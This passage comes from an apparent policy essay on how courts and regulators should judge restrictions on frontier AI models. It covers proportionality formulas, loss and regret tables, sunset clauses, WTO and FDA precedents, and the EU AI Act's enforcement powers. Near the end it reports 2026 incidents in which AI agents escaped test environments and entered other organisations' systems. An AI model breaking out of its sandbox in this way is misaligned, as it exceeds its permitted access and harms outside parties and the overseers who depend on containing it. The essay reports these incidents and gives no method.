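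Friedman and Sangiuliano report critics' objection that the rule fails when it matters most, because nobody could justify a very serious interference if both the size and the likelihood of the harm were uncertain. The early lockdowns of 2020 were severe and rested on premises that were only plausible, so they would score 2 on the simple scale and fail. Yet acting early against COVID-19 probably saved many lives.

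Alexy's refinement of the scale partly answers this. He divides each of the three grades into three, giving nine steps that double from 1 to 256. The doubling reflects his view that rights become harder and harder to override as an interference gets worse. The wider range also accommodates catastrophes. If mass death counts as 256 and suspension as 64, the lowest of the "serious" steps, then the government may act even on premises that are merely not evidently false, because 64 / (256 · ¼) = 1.

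But this creates the opposite problem, because gravity now ranges over a factor of 256, while weak evidence reduces it by at most a factor of four. Other things equal, a predicted catastrophe would outweigh every interference rated below 64 unless experts could call the prediction evidently false. Alexy allows judges to add finer grades for evidence, but they would then be distinguishing degrees of ignorance that nobody can measure.

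Alexy denies that the formula turns law into calculation, because each number stands for a statement, such as "this interference is serious", that somebody has to defend with arguments. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's account of the German court's case law is only partly accurate, and least suitable for the decisions in which the court found a statute unconstitutional. The formula can still help two officials who disagree about suspending a model see whether they differ over how bad an attack would be or how good the evidence is.

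### Precaution inside the proportionality test

Friedman and Sangiuliano start from the harm rather than the interference. They would have judges defer most when the harm is both grave and likely, least when it is neither, and moderately when it is only one of the two.

They apply this at every step of the test. A more serious or more likely harm makes the government's aim more important, reduces how much evidence it needs that the measure will help, strengthens its claim that milder measures would not be enough, and adds to the benefits in the final balancing. They also criticise Alexy's rule as harder to use before a law takes effect, because it depends on knowing how heavily the law interferes with a right. That criticism is less convincing for AI models, where people can usually predict a measure's burden better than the harm it is meant to prevent.

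Canadian criminal law already combines gravity and likelihood in this way. People commit a crime if they expose a sexual partner to a "significant risk" of a serious infection without disclosing that they have it. The Supreme Court considered a 0.05 to 0.26 per cent chance of transmission significant for HIV, but endorsed a ruling that a 1 to 2.5 per cent chance was not significant for hepatitis C.

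Friedman and Sangiuliano warn against simply assuming the worst, because that assumption would decide the case and make the proportionality test redundant. They want some evidence of how serious and how likely the harm is, more than a government's bare assertion but less than clear proof.

An obvious objection is that the likelihood of harm is often unknown. They answer that rough grades such as light, moderate and serious are enough, and that judges routinely use such grades in negligence cases. They add that doubt about likelihood may be tolerable when the harm is obviously severe, but concede that this approach reduces judges' discretion without eliminating it.

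The least-restrictive step raises a further difficulty, because a pathogen's deadliness is not evidence of whether a classifier would have stopped requests about it. The gravity of the harm can still justify deference there, but only because a mistake would do more harm. If judges wrongly strike down the measure, people may die, and if they wrongly uphold it, users lose a product for some time. If gravity counts at all four steps, one fact also helps the government four times, so it is important to establish that fact properly.

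Ondřejek and Horák go further, but only for emergencies, which they define by unusually serious danger and unusually little knowledge. They would have judges strike down an emergency measure only if it is manifestly unsuitable, unnecessary or disproportionate. In 2020, a German court rejected a rule that slaughterhouse workers take a COVID-19 test twice a week, because the authorities could have exempted some workers or tested only when there was a reason. Under their standard, the rule would have survived unless the existing evidence made it very likely that the milder options were as effective.

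This privilege is temporary because, as data accumulate, it becomes easier to show that a measure is manifestly wrong, and review grows stricter under the same legal test. The government also has to prove that the measure really addresses the emergency; otherwise the ordinary presumption for liberty applies. The article leaves open who must prove what at each step, which can decide a case.

This approach is harder to apply to AI models because the data may not accumulate. A new model can appear before anyone has finished studying the last one, and catastrophes are too rare to study statistically. An emergency defined by ignorance could then last indefinitely, which Ondřejek and Horák want to prevent. They also suggest that the less people know about a disaster, the worse they should expect it to be. Taken literally, this counts ignorance twice, as a reason for deference and as evidence of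 danger.

Before any dispute arises, legislatures can also decide how much precaution they want. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, describes the Act's bans on uses such as social scoring as precautionary, because they prevent a grave harm before anyone has demonstrated it. For high-risk systems, such as those that manage power grids, he finds that providers must instead reduce the risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and should not deploy a system if the remaining risk is unacceptable. However, the Act gives no numerical thresholds for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy, so developers, standards bodies and regulators have to decide what is acceptable. The Act's four tiers also classify uses, whereas a restriction on a frontier model often limits an ability that has both good and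 bad uses.

### Comparing the losses

Decision theorists show how bad a mistake would be by writing down each measure's loss in each possible state of the world. A measure's loss is the harm it fails to avert plus its burden. In the running example, suppose that without any measure, a narrow bypass (state N) would cause 100 units of harm and a general one (state G) would cause 800, and that one point of burden is as bad as one unit of harm. With the earlier figures for protection and burden, the classifier's loss is 5 + 5 = 10 in N and 560 + 5 = 565 in G.

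| Measure | Loss in N | Loss in G | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 10 | 565 | 565 | 465 |
| Vetted access | 50 | 160 | 160 | 60 |
| Suspension | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

A very cautious official would choose suspension because its worst possible loss is the smallest. Choosing this way requires no probabilities, and it makes sense for someone who could not survive the worst outcome. But it ignores probabilities even when there is good evidence about them, so the official would still choose suspension if the chance of a general bypass were one in a million.

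The choice also depends on which dangers the official lists. Friedman and Sangiuliano mention Cass Sunstein's objection that consistent precaution leads to paralysis, because precautions have harmful side effects. If switching to unmonitored open-weight models reduced suspension's protection to 85 per cent, as supposed earlier, its loss in G would rise to 120 + 100 = 220. Vetted access would then have the smallest worst loss, so the same caution would count against suspension, the tightest measure.

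Another method is to compare the measures by regret, which is how much more a measure loses than the best one for the actual situation. If the bypass is narrow, the classifier is best, and suspension loses 90 more. If the bypass is general, suspension is best, and vetted access loses 60 more. Vetted access has the smallest maximum regret, so an official who wants to avoid a large mistake in either direction would choose it.

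An awkward property of regret is that adding an option nobody would take can change the choice. Suppose someone proposes a fourth measure with losses of 150 in N and 40 in G. Its greatest regret is 140, so it isn't chosen. But it is now the best measure in G, which raises the greatest regret of vetted access to 120 and leaves that of suspension at 90. The official therefore switches from vetted access to suspension because of a proposal that everyone rejects. A defender of the method could reply that missed opportunities matter, but a lobbyist could manipulate the choice by adding proposals to the list.

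Officials who trust an estimate of p, the probability of a general bypass, can compare expected losses. The loss is 10 + 555p for the classifier, 50 + 110p for vetted access, and 100 for suspension. The classifier has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.09, vetted access from there to about 0.45, and suspension above that. At the probability of 0.15 used earlier, the losses are 93, 67 and 100.

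This method uses more of the evidence than the others, but it needs numbers that people may have to guess. If a general bypass threatened 3,000 units of harm instead of 800, suspension would be best at probabilities of about 0.11 and above, including 0.15. If each point of burden counted double, the classifier would be best at 0.15. People who value access and people who fear an attack could therefore agree on the probability but choose measures at opposite ends of the range.

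When experts can agree only on a range of probabilities, an official can choose the measure with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that range. For a range of 0.05 to 0.20, the worst-case expected losses are 121, 72 and 100, so the official would choose vetted access, at 72. If experts can't exclude 0.60, the figure for vetted access rises to 116, and the official would choose suspension, at 100. Greater uncertainty can therefore justify a tighter measure, but only if it adds higher probabilities to the range. Extending the original range down to 0.001 doesn't change the worst-case losses or the choice.

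### What people can undo, and what they can learn

The calculations so far apply to an official who decides only once. Often, though, an official can restrict a model now, learn more about its effects, and then loosen or tighten the restriction. This favours reversible choices. A developer can release a withheld model later but can't recall published weights, so withholding the model keeps more options open.

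The value of that option depends on what people learn in the meantime. Suppose that the losses in the table cover one year and arrive evenly, that p is 0.15, and that officials can run the week of testing considered earlier, which catches a general bypass 80 per cent of the time. There is a 12 per cent chance that the testers find one, after which suspension is best at a loss of 100. There is an 88 per cent chance that they find nothing. The probability of a general bypass then falls to about 0.034, and the classifier is best with an expected loss of about 29. The average over both results is

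0.12 × 100 + 0.88 × 28.9 ≈ 37.5,

compared with 66.5 for choosing vetted access now and never testing. Keeping vetted access in place during the week costs only about 1.3. In this case there is a strong argument for a short restriction, even though nobody yet knows whether it is necessary.

The argument weakens quickly if the assumptions change. If attackers would do all their damage in the first week, the results would come too late, and the temporary measure would in effect be the final decision. If a comparable open-weight model will appear in four to seven months, a year-long study would be of little use in deciding on this restriction. If a government extends a suspension while nobody runs any tests, it accepts the harm of delay without learning anything.

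A tight restriction can prevent learning, since nobody can observe how people misuse a suspended model. Limiting access to vetted users may reveal more than suspending the model or opening it to everyone, because experts can attack the model while most criminals can't use it. However, it reveals little about how ordinary users behave.

A temporary restriction can do harm that lifting it won't undo, though defenders of a pause sometimes treat delay as the safe default because people can end it later. A ten-day travel ban can make someone miss a parent's funeral. If a hospital's security team loses an AI model for a month, an attacker may find a flaw that the team would have patched. A small company may go bankrupt before it regains access.

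An official therefore has to compare two kinds of irreversible harm. Supporters of restriction usually argue that the two differ in scale, since a missed patch can ruin an organisation while an engineered pandemic could kill millions. This is a good argument where the evidence makes the larger harm a realistic possibility. It is much weaker in cyber security, where the harm a restriction prevents by stopping an attack may be the same size as the harm it causes by delaying a patch.

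### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should have before regulating AI at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are measurable or have happened before, so evidence about a new kind of harm may be missing because few people have looked for it. The paper compares some calls for more evidence with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation.

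That comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong in a particular case. The paper's recommendations are also milder than its argument might suggest. It proposes 15 regulatory goals, mostly ways to produce and share evidence, such as registering models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These are much less burdensome than withdrawing a model, so under Alexy's rule their premises can be less certain. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still oppose a suspension.

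The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that restricting access is the right strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They recommend making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A model that writes a persuasive email often has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, so they would rely more on defences such as email filters than on restrictions in the model.

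Some critics object to limiting who may have powerful models because such limits become harder to enforce as models become cheaper to build. Limits also concentrate power in a few companies and leave society dependent on barriers that may fail all at once. These critics consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, so they prefer measures that help under many assumptions about the future. This approach is closer to keeping regret small than to comparing expected losses.

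The main objection is that defences may not be ready in time. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project replied that people are already adopting AI quickly and that AI systems could speed up AI research. If that is right, institutions won't have decades to adapt. Resilience also works less well against pathogens than against phishing emails, because email filters improve with every failed attack, while a society may have few chances to learn from pandemics.

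Evidence from 2026 gives each side some support. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, which fits the claim that access restrictions are hard to sustain. But defenders can use even a few months to prepare, so a temporary restriction can support resilience as long as defenders still have access.

The disagreement is smaller for light measures than for tight ones. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, and that governments need to be able to track what the industry is doing. They still disagreed about how fast AI will advance. That speed matters most for a tight restriction because it determines how much time there is to learn before acting.

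### Which features of a case matter

The presumption for liberty is most convincing when tests can settle the question soon, the harm in the meantime is limited, and the government controls the missing information. A government that could have run a week of tests and didn't should not be able to use the remaining uncertainty to justify a restriction. The presumption is least convincing when the evidence would come only from an irreversible disaster.

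Precaution is easier to justify when there is specific evidence of grave and irreversible harm, such as a test in which a model completes a dangerous task, and the restriction would keep attackers from getting that ability. The case for caution is stronger for publishing such a model's weights than for selling access to it, because the developer can later shut off access. The emergency standard adds to the justification only if the ignorance is unavoidable and likely to be temporary.

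Expected loss is the best guide when experts can defend at least a range of probabilities and people broadly agree on how to weigh burdens against harm. Otherwise, minimising regret is a reasonable fallback if the list of options is fixed beforehand. Minimising the worst loss is defensible only if the worst outcome is far worse than anything the restriction could cause. Resilience should take priority when a substitute for the restricted model already exists or is about to appear, since the restriction then mostly burdens people who obey it.

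In the running example, with p at 0.15, minimising either expected loss or regret leads to vetted access, and Alexy's formula permits it if the evidence is plausible. Suspension is best only for someone who minimises the worst loss, or who thinks a general bypass is much likelier or much more harmful than the example assumes. Someone who defends a suspension therefore has to state one of those positions openly. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify it, because most of these methods lead to a milder measure under the same uncertainty.

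## Which procedures can take the place of the comparison?

An official who suspends a model without knowing whether a classifier would have been enough can still record the danger, consult experts, set an end date and collect data that would reveal a mistake. Lawyers call duties like these procedural safeguards. They govern how a restriction is chosen, explained, reviewed or ended. Although they do not identify the least restrictive measure, some make it more likely that someone will, and others limit the harm if no one does.

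### Before the decision

"Public safety" is a legitimate aim, but it is too broad to check a measure against. The official should name the exact threat, for example that a known bypass lets untrained people get laboratory instructions for a certain group of viruses. Other people can then check whether the measure addresses that threat and, later, whether the threat has passed, even if nobody knows how well the measure works. This safeguard fails if the description is so loose that any restriction fits it. The description can also be too narrow. Popelier and Van De Heyning (2013), in *Procedural Rationality*, observe that British courts tend to define a measure's objective so narrowly that they exclude the alternatives.

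Independent experts can partly make up for a missing probability. They should describe the danger, estimate its size and likelihood as far as they can, say what they don't know, and consider the side effects of acting and of doing nothing. The official then has to explain any departure from their conclusions. In the running example, experts could settle the same-protection comparison between the classifier and vetted access by raising the lower end of their range for a general bypass from 0.05 to 0.10, because the two measures switch order at about 0.08. But many of the people who know a model best work for its developer, and people may mistake a panel's guess for a finding.

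The official should also list the milder measures they considered, with the reason for rejecting each one. The list can't replace the missing comparison, but it shows whether anyone attempted one. Each reason is also a prediction that later evidence can test. If the official rejected a classifier because attackers would beat it within a week, testers can check whether attackers do. The list is worthless if the official writes it after choosing the measure and includes only alternatives that nobody would defend.

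Through notice and a hearing, an official tells the people affected what is planned and lets them respond before the measure takes effect. They may have facts the official lacks. A developer may know that it can repair a bypass by Friday, and a hospital knows what its security team would lose. A hearing does little good if the evidence is secret or if only the developer may attend. Notice can also defeat the measure, because a laboratory that expects a ban on publishing its weights could publish them before the ban begins.

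### How judges check the procedure

Popelier and Van De Heyning use the term "procedural rationality" for review in which judges examine how lawmakers reached a decision instead of weighing its effects themselves. They propose it for cases where courts leave lawmakers wide discretion. Courts grant that discretion because lawmakers supposedly have advantages over judges, so judges can reasonably ask whether lawmakers used those advantages.

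The European Court of Human Rights has often reviewed decisions this way. In *Hirst* (2005), it ruled against Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners, partly because Parliament had not substantively debated whether the ban was still justified. In *Evans* (2007), it upheld a British law that let a man withdraw his consent to the use of frozen embryos. The judges pointed to the expert commission and public consultation that had preceded the law. In *Konstantin Markin*, Russia argued that giving servicemen parental leave would weaken its army, but it had not studied how many men would take the leave.

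*Hatton*, a case about night flights at Heathrow airport, shows that judges can disagree about the same procedure. In 2001 a chamber of the court ruled for the residents because the government had not properly studied how to reach its economic aims with the least burden on their rights. Two years later the Grand Chamber reversed the ruling on their right to respect for home and family life. It found the investigation adequate and held that a government does not need comprehensive data on every aspect of a problem before deciding.

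Judges can also accept a procedure without asking whether it works. In *Marcic*, sewers had repeatedly flooded a man's home, and the House of Lords was satisfied because Parliament had appointed an independent regulator to handle complaints. According to Popelier and Van De Heyning, the judges didn't examine whether complaining to the regulator worked. They find similar leniency in Belgian rulings on aircraft noise and closer scrutiny in Germany. They propose a set of minimum guarantees, because a detailed compulsory procedure would encourage compliance for show.

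### After the decision

A time limit, or sunset clause, compensates for not knowing how long a danger will last. It also requires a measure's supporters to act, since the measure ends unless they renew it. A restriction on one AI model might sensibly last the few months until attackers can probably get an open-weight equivalent. During the pandemic, courts mostly treated a short duration as making a measure's burden lighter. Some constitutional lawyers would add a separate principle of temporariness to the proportionality test, which would require the government to justify the duration itself, such as why a curfew lasts ten weeks instead of four. A time limit fails if renewal becomes routine, or if even a short restriction causes a total loss, as when a chaplain cannot reach a dying patient.

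A duty to gather data directly addresses ignorance about a measure's effects. An official who suspends a model can have testers attack it in private, and one who limits access can record what the vetted users find. People often neglect this duty because gathering data costs money and the results may embarrass whoever imposed the measure. They may also collect what is easy to count, such as blocked requests, when the decision depends on something else.

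The official should also set dates when someone with the power to loosen the measure must review the data, because otherwise the data will not change anything. Reviews tend to fail if the reviewer imposed the measure or can only accept or reject it as a whole.

Conditions for lifting a measure compensate for the lack of an agreed standard of safety. Germany's emergency brake had such a condition, since it ended in a district after five working days in a row below the infection level that triggered it. In the running example, an official could promise to replace vetted access with the classifier once the probability of a general bypass falls below 0.08. A week of testing that would catch such a bypass 80 per cent of the time brings the probability from 0.30 to

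(0.30 × 0.2) / (0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70) ≈ 0.079.

One clean week is therefore just enough for somebody who starts at 0.30. Somebody who starts at 0.50 would still be at 0.17 and would need a second clean week, which would lower the figure to about 0.04 if the two tests were independent. Stating the condition before testing makes people decide how many clean weeks they need without knowing the result. A condition such as "until the model is proven safe" is useless because no test result could meet it.

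An appeal lets an independent body correct the official's factual errors, but the ruling often comes too late. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on Newfoundland's travel ban almost six years after the ban began. Most AI models would be off the market before a ruling that slow, so a useful appeal process must include a quick way to ask for the measure to be suspended.

Independent audits show whether a measure works in practice as it does on paper. For example, an auditor could find a fault like the one in the software around an Anthropic classifier, which kept sending text after a block. Audit duties for AI have begun to reach American state law, through SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California. The California bill, as drafted in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of their misconduct. This oversight addresses the incentive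 to be lenient that auditors have when the developer chooses and pays them. However, registering auditors doesn't settle what they should measure, and there is no agreed test yet for how much protection a restriction gives.

### How well time limits have worked

Governments have used sunset clauses for decades, with mixed results. Within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, Britain's Parliament passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act that would expire after six months unless renewed. Parliament renewed or re-enacted the Act's powers for a quarter of a century, then replaced them with a permanent law. In the United States, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire in December 2005, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

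The government had used one of the two remaining provisions to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, which the public learned from a leak in 2013. An independent oversight board then examined the programme and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave Congress a reason to act, but the facts came from the leak and from the board, which had access to secret files. Most of the public did not have these facts at earlier renewals.

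As safeguards, Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 set most of its temporary powers to expire after two years, required ministers to report on them every two months, and had the House of Commons vote every six months on whether to keep them. The Commons voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and agreed without a count in October 2021. MPs had only 90 minutes to debate the first renewal and could not keep some powers while rejecting others.

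The reviews had some effect. Ministers let some powers lapse early, and the approaching votes gave critics leverage to demand more say over new restrictions. But when prosecutors reviewed the early charges under the Act's power to detain people who might be infectious, they found that every one had been wrong. Parliament still kept that power through the first two votes. The votes also didn't cover the most severe restrictions, the lockdowns in England, because ministers had imposed those under a 1984 public health law with its own rules on review and expiry.

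A simple model helps explain why the quality of a review matters so much. Suppose a restriction is no longer justified and each review has the same chance q of ending it. If reviews take place every T months, the restriction lasts T/q months on average. With a review every six months and a 20 per cent chance each time, that is 30 months. Reviewing every three months would halve the average to 15 months if the chance at each review stayed at 20 per cent. But if each review had half as much new evidence to consider, and was half as likely to end the restriction as a result, the average would still be 30 months. A government therefore gains little from frequent reviews unless someone is producing evidence between them.

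### Provisional measures in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) combined several of these safeguards in its 1995 Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. A country normally needs a scientific risk assessment before it can restrict imports on these grounds. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided that the country relies on the pertinent information available, seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment, and reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

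A country can lose a WTO dispute if it merely waits for better evidence. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), Japan required exporters to prove for each variety of fruit that their treatment killed the codling moth, even if it already worked on other varieties. The WTO's Appellate Body held that Japan had not sought evidence on whether the variety mattered. It also held that Japan had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable period, since about four years had passed and the evidence would have been fairly easy to collect. A government that suspended an AI model would fail by the same standard if it gathered general reports on AI risk but never tested whether a classifier could contain the danger.

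In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from scientific uncertainty. Article 5.7 applies when there is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment, not merely when scientists who have studied a question at length still can't exclude a danger.

Even these conditions haven't kept provisional measures short. In 2003 the EU provisionally banned five hormones for cattle while it sought more complete evidence, and the ban has lasted more than twenty years. In 2008 the Appellate Body could not determine whether the ban met Article 5.7. The EU and the United States later settled their dispute by agreeing on a quota for hormone-free beef. Article 5.7's "reasonable period" is flexible enough to suit different kinds of research, but a ban doesn't end automatically when the period is over.

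The SPS Agreement also adopts the target reading of the least-restrictive test. Each country chooses its own level of protection, and a reasonably available alternative counts against the country's measure if it reaches that level and restricts trade significantly less. In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), the Appellate Body added that if a country doesn't state its target precisely enough, judges may infer it from the measure the country applied. With a vague target, the test can therefore end up close to the same-protection reading, which favours the tighter measure. This gives governments a reason to be vague unless the law also requires them to state the level.

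*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007) concerned a different WTO rule, the health exception in the general agreement on trade in goods. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres because they wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry dengue. The Appellate Body ruled that the country challenging the ban must identify possible alternatives. The defending country may then show that an alternative is not reasonably available, for example because of prohibitive cost, or that it would contribute less to the ban's aim.

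The EU, which brought the case, proposed options such as landfill, incineration and recycling. The judges found that some carried health risks of their own, others were too expensive, and Brazil already used some alongside the ban. They accepted the ban as necessary although nobody had measured how many illnesses it prevented. Brazil still lost, because it exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc for reasons unrelated to health, and because its courts had let importers bring in used tyres.

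With this division of labour, a government does not have to disprove every possible alternative. The arrangement works well when the challenger knows the field, as the EU knew waste disposal. An AI developer could name safeguards for its own model, but a small security firm that has lost access could do so only if the government or the developer had to publish what each safeguard achieved in tests. Brazil's exemption also shows that a careful comparison of alternatives cannot justify a restriction whose exceptions have nothing to do with the danger.

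### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related problem with medical software that learns. If a company retrains a program that detects tumours in scans, the new version may be better on average but worse for some patients. Requiring a new application for every update would delay improvements, but letting companies update freely would leave new versions unreviewed. In 2022, Congress therefore gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

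Under the FDA's guidance, the company uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes. It may then release an update without a new application as long as it follows the plan. Suppose the plan requires the retrained program to find at least 92 per cent of tumours in a fixed set of scans, and at least 90 per cent in every group of patients. A version that finds 94 per cent overall but only 87 per cent in patients over 80 would not qualify.

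A restriction on a frontier model could use the same idea in reverse. The developer and the regulator would agree at the start which test results would move the model from suspension to vetted access, and from there to general sale with a classifier. The developer would then know what to work towards, and the regulator could not quietly raise the standard after a good result. They could also agree which findings would tighten the restriction again.

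The comparison with medical devices has limits. A program that reads scans has one task and a known group of patients, and doctors can often establish the right answer. A general model has many uses, and attackers adapt to its safeguards. The FDA also expects each planned change to keep the device within its intended use, but the most worrying changes in a frontier model are abilities that nobody planned. If a developer tests successive versions against the same attacks, the scores can improve just because the model has become good at that test. A plan for lifting a restriction would need new attacks from independent testers and a clause returning the decision to the regulator if something unforeseen appeared.

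### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. For a recall, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to all requests. The most severe measure therefore has fewer explicit conditions than a milder one, although the Commission would still have to respect proportionality.

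The Commission's AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the developer before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The dialogue can partly replace a comparison of alternatives, because the developer knows which safeguards it could build. But the dialogue is optional, and the developer has a reason to offer the least burdensome commitment the Commission might accept.

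Although the Act uses the word "requests", the European Commission's *Article 101* provides for fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if a developer fails to comply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase such a fine. The article gives the Court this power only over fines, so if a developer challenged the restriction itself, EU judges would probably apply the lighter review they usually give to complex technical decisions.

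*Article 94*, a page in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, reproduces the provision that gives developers the procedural rights in EU product law, set out in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision, communicate the decision without delay and explain how to challenge it. Before deciding, it must give the company at least ten working days to be heard. If urgency makes that impossible, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

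The Commission added more detailed rules in July 2026, after a consultation that ran from 12 March to 9 April (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives developers at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings that may lead to a fine, up from 14 in the draft (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). The response may run to 50 pages plus annexes, and the developer can see the documents the findings rely on, except for confidential passages. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see nearly the whole file if they agree to keep it secret.

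Other provisions help the Commission find missing facts. It can require as much access to a model's weights and source code as the developer's own staff have, and it can have the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried. It may appoint independent experts after considering their ownership, staff and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert who lacks independence. Many specialists in frontier models have worked for or with the companies that build them, so the Commission may have to choose between the most independent experts and the most experienced ones.

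The regulation is weakest on emergencies. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie (first-look) finding that the developer broke the Act. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these measures and no schedule for renewing them. EU competition law contains a similar power, but it requires a risk of "serious and irreparable" damage and limits each order to a specified period. The Commission may reopen a closed case if the risk from a model changes significantly, but no article obliges it to lift an interim measure when the risk falls. If Article 18 applies to interim measures, it would at least require a prompt review after a postponed hearing. A developer might also argue that the Commission had no authority to create this power in rules about evaluations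 and fines.

These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information soon after, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

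The summer's incidents, in which agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, put more pressure on the Commission. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the AI Office's inquiries. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The Act exempts some research, and the agents had escaped during tests.

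In early November the Commission sent both companies further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A duty to report produces facts only if whoever must report has them, and Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

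Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings soon, with a possible delay until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. There is no public report of a restriction or recall under Article 93, so nobody knows whether its safeguards would work under pressure.

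### Can a good procedure excuse a bad measure?

The main objection to relying on procedure is that it can make an unjustified restriction look legitimate. Officials can consult experts, list alternatives and hold a hearing before imposing the restriction they had always intended. The record may even make the restriction harder to overturn, because judges may defer to what looks like a careful process. In *Animal Defenders International* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio, relying heavily on how thoroughly Parliament and the British courts had examined it. Popelier and Van De Heyning note that five dissenting judges criticised this reliance on procedure in a case where the state's discretion was supposed to be narrow.

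Procedure can also favour people who already have influence. Article 18 gives a hearing to the company that supplies the model, but not to the hospital, independent researcher or foreign customer that would lose access. A developer that agrees to a restriction to keep good relations with regulators has no reason to argue these users' case. A hearing limited to the developer may therefore leave out most of the restriction's burden.

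Defenders of procedure reply that it produces the missing facts, but this is true only of facts that someone can measure in time. A week of testing can show whether a known bypass is general, and a hearing can reveal that a hospital depends on the model. Evaluators with compulsory access to the weights can find out whether an ability is really gone. But no hearing or review will reveal how many catastrophes a restriction prevented, or which attacks nobody has yet discovered. On those questions, a procedure can only limit the harm from a mistake, for instance by setting an early end date for the restriction or compensating people who lost access.

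A practical way to tell whether a review is only for show is to ask the official beforehand what result would end the measure. If no result would, nothing the review finds can matter. Judges can also keep some checks on the substance of a measure. A measure that protects less and burdens people more than an available alternative should fail, however carefully the government prepared it.

Critics can also object that procedure delays needed restrictions. The Commission was still sending questions months after the summer's incidents. That may have been prudent, because it did not know which models were involved or what had happened in Europe. If the danger had been immediate, the same caution could have been harmful. An emergency procedure therefore has to let officials act before they have completed every step.

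### What an emergency can postpone

The running example shows why postponing a hearing differs greatly from cancelling it. Assume again that the losses cover one year and arrive evenly, and that the probability of a general bypass is 0.15. The expected yearly loss is about 93 with the classifier and 66.5 with vetted access. Waiting two weeks for a hearing before moving from the classifier to vetted access therefore costs about

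(93.25 − 66.5) × 2/52 ≈ 1.

Now suppose that the developer could prove the bypass narrow in half of the cases in which it really is narrow. In those cases, returning to the classifier would save 40 units a year. If the official imposes vetted access at once and never holds the hearing, the expected cost over the remaining 50 weeks is

0.85 × 0.5 × 40 × 50/52 ≈ 16.

In this example, the best choice is to act first and hear the developer within two weeks, and acting without ever hearing the developer is by far the worst. The case for acting first would be much stronger if a general bypass were certain, because the loss from waiting would rise from 1 unit to nearly 16. The figures are invented, but a similar result will hold whenever the danger is urgent and the developer has information that could change the decision.

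| Safeguard | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
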